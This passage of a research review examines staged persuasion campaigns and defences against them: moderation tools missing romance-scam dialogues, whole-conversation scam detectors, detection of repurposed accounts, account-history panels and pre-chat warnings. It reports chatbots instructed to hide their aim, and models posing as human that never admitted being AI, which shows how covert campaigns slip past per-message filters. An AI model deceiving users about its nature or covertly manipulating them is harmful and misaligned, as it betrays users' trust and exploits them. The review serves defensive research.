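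To study the effect on users, developers could use simulations to find faults in the test procedure and choose which models to test first. They would need human trials to establish whether familiarity with an assistant makes its arguments more convincing, by how much, how long the effect lasts and how users react when the assistant switches to persuasion. Once a human trial has answered these questions for a few topics, researchers could use a simulation to predict the results for a new topic before running a trial on it. The simulation would have to predict how much more persuasive a familiar assistant is than an unfamiliar one, because it could get the average opinion change right and still get that difference wrong.

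## What can detect or weaken a staged campaign?

A filter that judges messages one at a time can't detect the harmless phase of staged persuasion, because each message in that phase is acceptable. Platforms have a better chance of detecting it if they check an account's history and who runs it, but sincere people also change their names and subjects, so these changes don't prove manipulation. A warning shown just before a chatbot starts arguing can roughly halve the chatbot's persuasive effect. The experiments did not test whether a warning would still work after weeks of friendly contact.

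### Nothing to find in any one message

Gressel and colleagues, whose week-long trial compared human and AI partners, also tested three tools for screening messages: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API. They could not ethically send real victims' conversations to these companies, so they used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write 250 romance-baiting dialogues. Each lasted seven simulated days, with 30 to 50 turns a day, and covered only the stages in which the scammer makes contact and builds trust. They also used GPT-4.1 to check that the dialogues contained the expected tactics, and three experts on these scams reviewed 40% of them.

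A dialogue counted as flagged if a tool flagged any message in it. OpenAI's tool flagged 18.8% of the dialogues and the other two flagged 2% or fewer, but every flag was a mistake. For example, a friendly joke about the other person's awkwardness was flagged as harassment.

Llama Guard did much better on cruder fraud, flagging 97.6% of simulated tax scams, which used threats and urgency, and 75.6% of scams about overpayments in online shopping. The other two tools flagged none of these because they mainly detect abusive language, so their failure on romance baiting is not specific to trust-building.

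Long conversations also give a filter more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags 18.8% of dialogues, each 210 to 350 turns long, that is roughly one mistaken flag for every 1,000 to 1,700 messages. A more sensitive filter would make more of these mistakes, and the messages would still contain nothing for it to find.

The dialogues ended before anyone asked for money, so the test can't show whether the tools would have caught the request. All the dialogues were also written by one model, and real scammers may be clumsier. The test does show that a developer who relies on these tools has no protection during the harmless phase.

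### Reading the whole conversation

Gressel and colleagues recommend tools that follow the course of a conversation and look for patterns such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of money. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) describes a detector that keeps a running summary of the conversation. It caught 108 of 110 scams taken from real sources and wrongly flagged 4 of 150 ordinary conversations, or 2.7%.

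One of the two scams it missed was a romance-baiting exchange that read like a chat between acquaintances and never reached a payment, a link or a request for secrecy. The summary helps a detector connect a request with what came before it, but only after the scammer makes the request. An alarm then is still useful if the victim hasn't yet sent any money.

False alarms would be a problem on a large messaging service. If one conversation in 1,000 were a scam, then out of 100,000 conversations the detector would catch about 98 of the 100 scams and wrongly flag about 2,700 other conversations. Only about one flag in 29 would be correct. That accuracy may be acceptable for privately warning users, but not for closing accounts.

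Scammers also make it hard for any company to see the whole conversation. Gressel and colleagues found that scam workers move promising victims to encrypted apps early. Senior scammers make the request for money, so the company whose AI model drafts the friendly messages may never see that request.

Asking the other person whether they are an AI doesn't help much either. Gressel and colleagues instructed three AI models to pose as a human and asked them questions such as "Are you a bot?" None of the models ever identified itself as an AI.

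### Accounts that change identity

A platform can see things that a single reader can't, such as an account's old names and deleted posts. Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer (2020), in *Misleading Repurposing on Twitter*, studied accounts that changed their identity or purpose, kept their followers and hid their past. One of them had posted only Islamic quotations and promised to follow back anyone who followed it. Then it deleted its old tweets, became @QtrGov, and spread a rumour of a coup in Qatar with a fake video of gunshots. It had about 90,000 followers.

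Elmas and colleagues trained a program on accounts they had sorted by hand. It compares an account's name and description before and after a username change and checks for any trace of the old identity. People who change their usernames for ordinary reasons often leave a trace, such as an old username or email address.

Among accounts that Twitter had already linked to state-backed operations, the program found 90% of the repurposed ones, and 96% of its flags were correct. Among accounts with at least 5,000 followers, it found 93% of the repurposed ones but also wrongly flagged 37% of the others. The 37% figure overstates the error rate for ordinary users, because an earlier version of the program had picked out these accounts for their drastic changes. Elmas and colleagues advise having an expert check every flag.

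They then ran the program on 1.57 million popular accounts and flagged 106,548, or about 7%. Twitter had suspended about a fifth of these by May 2022.

Even experts can't always tell a deceptive change from a sincere one. People change their names when they marry, teenagers rename their accounts after a new favourite singer, and companies rebrand, as when musical.ly became TikTok. In one batch of 1,000 accounts, the two expert annotators were unsure about 278 and disagreed on another 33.

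The definition of repurposing also excludes a form of staged persuasion. Elmas and colleagues found 43 Russian troll accounts that began with politically neutral profiles and later adopted a political stance. They called this stealthy and potentially malicious but did not count it as repurposing, because each account still appeared to belong to the same person. A program trained on their labels would therefore learn not to flag it.

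Looking for a change in how an account writes might catch such cases. When Elmas and colleagues used this method alone, it found only 57% of the repurposed accounts in the state-backed set and 36% of the popular ones. They had just 1% of all tweets, so a platform with complete records could probably do better. But the method could also flag creators who sincerely take up politics, and it could miss an operator who changed the subject gradually.

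### Channels for sale

Cuevas, Horta Ribeiro and Christin (2025), in *Chameleon Channels*, followed 4,641 YouTube channels for sale on Fameswap, an online marketplace for social media accounts. Within about five months, 1,024 of them had taken on a new identity. One channel with 1.19 million subscribers switched from posting entertaining facts to posting political news.

On average, the repurposed channels kept gaining subscribers, and YouTube suspended them no more often than other channels on the marketplace. New subscribers may have masked some departures, but there was no general loss of subscribers. Buyers can therefore keep a channel's reach after completely changing its subject, though subscriber counts don't show whether anyone trusted the new content.

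To estimate how common this is, Cuevas and colleagues sampled 1.4 million channels and found 10,200 that had changed their handle, or username, in early 2025. They used an AI model to judge which of these had been repurposed. The model had a false positive rate of 4.9% and a false negative rate of 3.8%. They estimated that about 0.25% of all channels were repurposed in three months.

A correct detection doesn't prove bad intent. Of the repurposed channels from Fameswap, 53% went on to post about subjects that YouTube's policies treat as sensitive, mainly politics, news, religion and money. Many of the others made harmless changes, such as from a sports page to a musician's page, and a platform that punished every repurposed channel would punish those too.

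### Showing people an account's history

A platform can show readers an account's history and let them judge it for themselves. Facebook has shown its pages' creation dates and recent name changes since 2018, as Leathern and Rodgers (2018) announced for the company. X added an "About this account" panel in November 2025. It shows an account's location, join date and username changes, according to Human Rights Watch's *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025).

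*Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) followed 8,200 politically engaged accounts that claimed to be in the US. The panel placed half of them elsewhere. After it appeared, these mismatched accounts posted 13.1% less, compared with the accounts whose locations matched. The fall was 21.8% among mismatched accounts that had changed their username and 8.3% among those that hadn't. The panel revealed locations and username changes together, so the study can't separate their effects.

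Readers did not seem to react. The likely change in engagement per post ranged from a 7% drop to a 5% rise, which is consistent with no change. Chuai and colleagues suggest that few people open a profile before replying to a post or sharing it. Facebook has tried making the location more visible by showing it on every post from large pages and Instagram accounts (*Making Pages and Accounts More Transparent*, 2020).

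Chuai and colleagues measured how accounts behaved after the panel appeared, not how many deceptive accounts it exposed. Before the panel appeared, the mismatched accounts had posted more about scams and cryptocurrency than the others but had no distinctive political leaning. Many of them may therefore have been trying to make money.

The labels are also sometimes wrong. Fortune (2025) reported that X listed the American author Hank Green as being in Japan. People also move abroad or hide their location for safety, and Human Rights Watch warns that the panel could expose users to repression by foreign governments. Chuai and colleagues therefore advise platforms to treat a mismatch as a sign of risk, not as grounds for punishment.

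The labels are more useful to investigators who already have a suspect. A researcher had long suspected Iran of controlling accounts that posed as British people commenting on Scottish independence. The panel showed that one of these accounts had connected through an Iranian version of the app, as Huo (2025) reported for NPR.

During the harmless phase, the best clue that accounts belong to the same campaign is that they share operators, because this doesn't depend on what they post. Under Facebook's *Making Pages More Transparent and Accountable* (2019), when the company removes a page, it may also remove others with the same administrators, even if those pages haven't broken enough rules to be removed on their own. The policy could stop pages like the celebrity fan pages of 2018 before their operators turn them political. It could also remove an innocent page, and operators can avoid it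 by keeping their accounts separate.

### Three kinds of warning

Warnings are meant to make people harder to persuade, so they could work even when nobody has detected the campaign. Three recent papers measured how much a message shown just before a chat reduced a chatbot's influence.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Some saw no label, some saw a label saying the content was AI-generated, and some saw both that label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

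*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a more general warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning explained that people can instruct AI models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. The chatbots then usually argued against the participant's view, on housing in one experiment and various political questions in the other.

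*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* describes an attack on a chatbot's credibility. Its 2,144 American participants each held a misconception about economics, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, and ChatGPT tried to correct it. The strongest message attacking ChatGPT's credibility claimed that its training data favoured the other party's sources, and included a picture of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

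| Message before the chat | Cut in persuasion | Effect on attitudes to AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" label | None detected | No meaningful change in warmth towards the chatbot | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr |
| Label plus the chatbot's instructions | About 50% | Chatbot rated 5 points colder out of 100 | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr |
| General warning about AI persuasion | 46% | No significant change in trust in AI | Orchinik and Rand |
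| Claim of bias against one's party | 28% | Trust in AI fell by 0.10 SD | *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs* |

The label probably failed because at least 98% of participants recognised that they were talking to an AI even without it. A label might matter much more to the victim of a romance scam, who believes they are talking to a human.

Disclosing the instructions reduced the average shift in opinion from 12.6 points to 6.3. But this safeguard relies on the persuader's honesty, and an operator who has spent a month hiding an aim won't reveal it. Regulators could require companies and campaigns to disclose their instructions, though this wouldn't affect covert operations.

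A school or a platform could give a general warning without the operator's cooperation. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for added no significant protection. Taken together, the warnings with and without that detail cut persuasion by 48%, but this figure averages percentage cuts across topics on which the chatbots had very different effects. When Orchinik and Rand pooled the results in points instead, the warnings reduced persuasion by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

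The claim of party bias had the clearest drawback. The researchers had told ChatGPT to stay truthful while arguing for the consensus among economists, so people who resisted it were rejecting accurate information. In the control group, 34.4% completely gave up their misconception, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strongest message. Participants also became less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions.

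The other warnings may also make true claims less persuasive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure weakened a chatbot's arguments that were based on facts and evidence. Orchinik and Rand found that their warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally, but they left its effect on beneficial persuasion to future research. Ideally, a warning would make people resist false claims more than true ones, but none of these experiments showed that.

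### A warning given weeks earlier

None of the experiments in these papers tested whether a warning given at the start would still work weeks later, after a harmless phase. In each, people read the warning and then had one short conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that their disclosure might lose its effect as people get used to it.

An early warning may fade, because people forget and a month of useful answers would look like evidence that the warning had been unnecessary. Feedback on accuracy wouldn't expose the chatbot either, because its answers would be accurate until the switch. But someone who remembered the warning might recognise the first political argument as what they had been told to expect. Friestad and Wright's theory suggests that they could then reinterpret the earlier friendliness.

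Researchers could find out by adding the warning to a four-week trial. They would randomly assign people to see it on the first day, just before the argument on the last day, or never. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure reduced persuasion by 0.25 SD. If that effect halved over a month, the trial would need about 1,000 people in each group to detect the remaining 0.125 SD, or fewer if it also used a survey from before the trial.

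A platform could avoid the delay by warning people when an account changes. According to Elmas and colleagues, Facebook already notifies followers when a popular page changes its name. Cuevas and colleagues want YouTube to tell subscribers about major changes in a large channel's identity or content. A name-change alert would have told followers that @naughtykermit had become @army_of_jesus_, but not that the account later switched from prayers to memes about Trump and Clinton under the same name.
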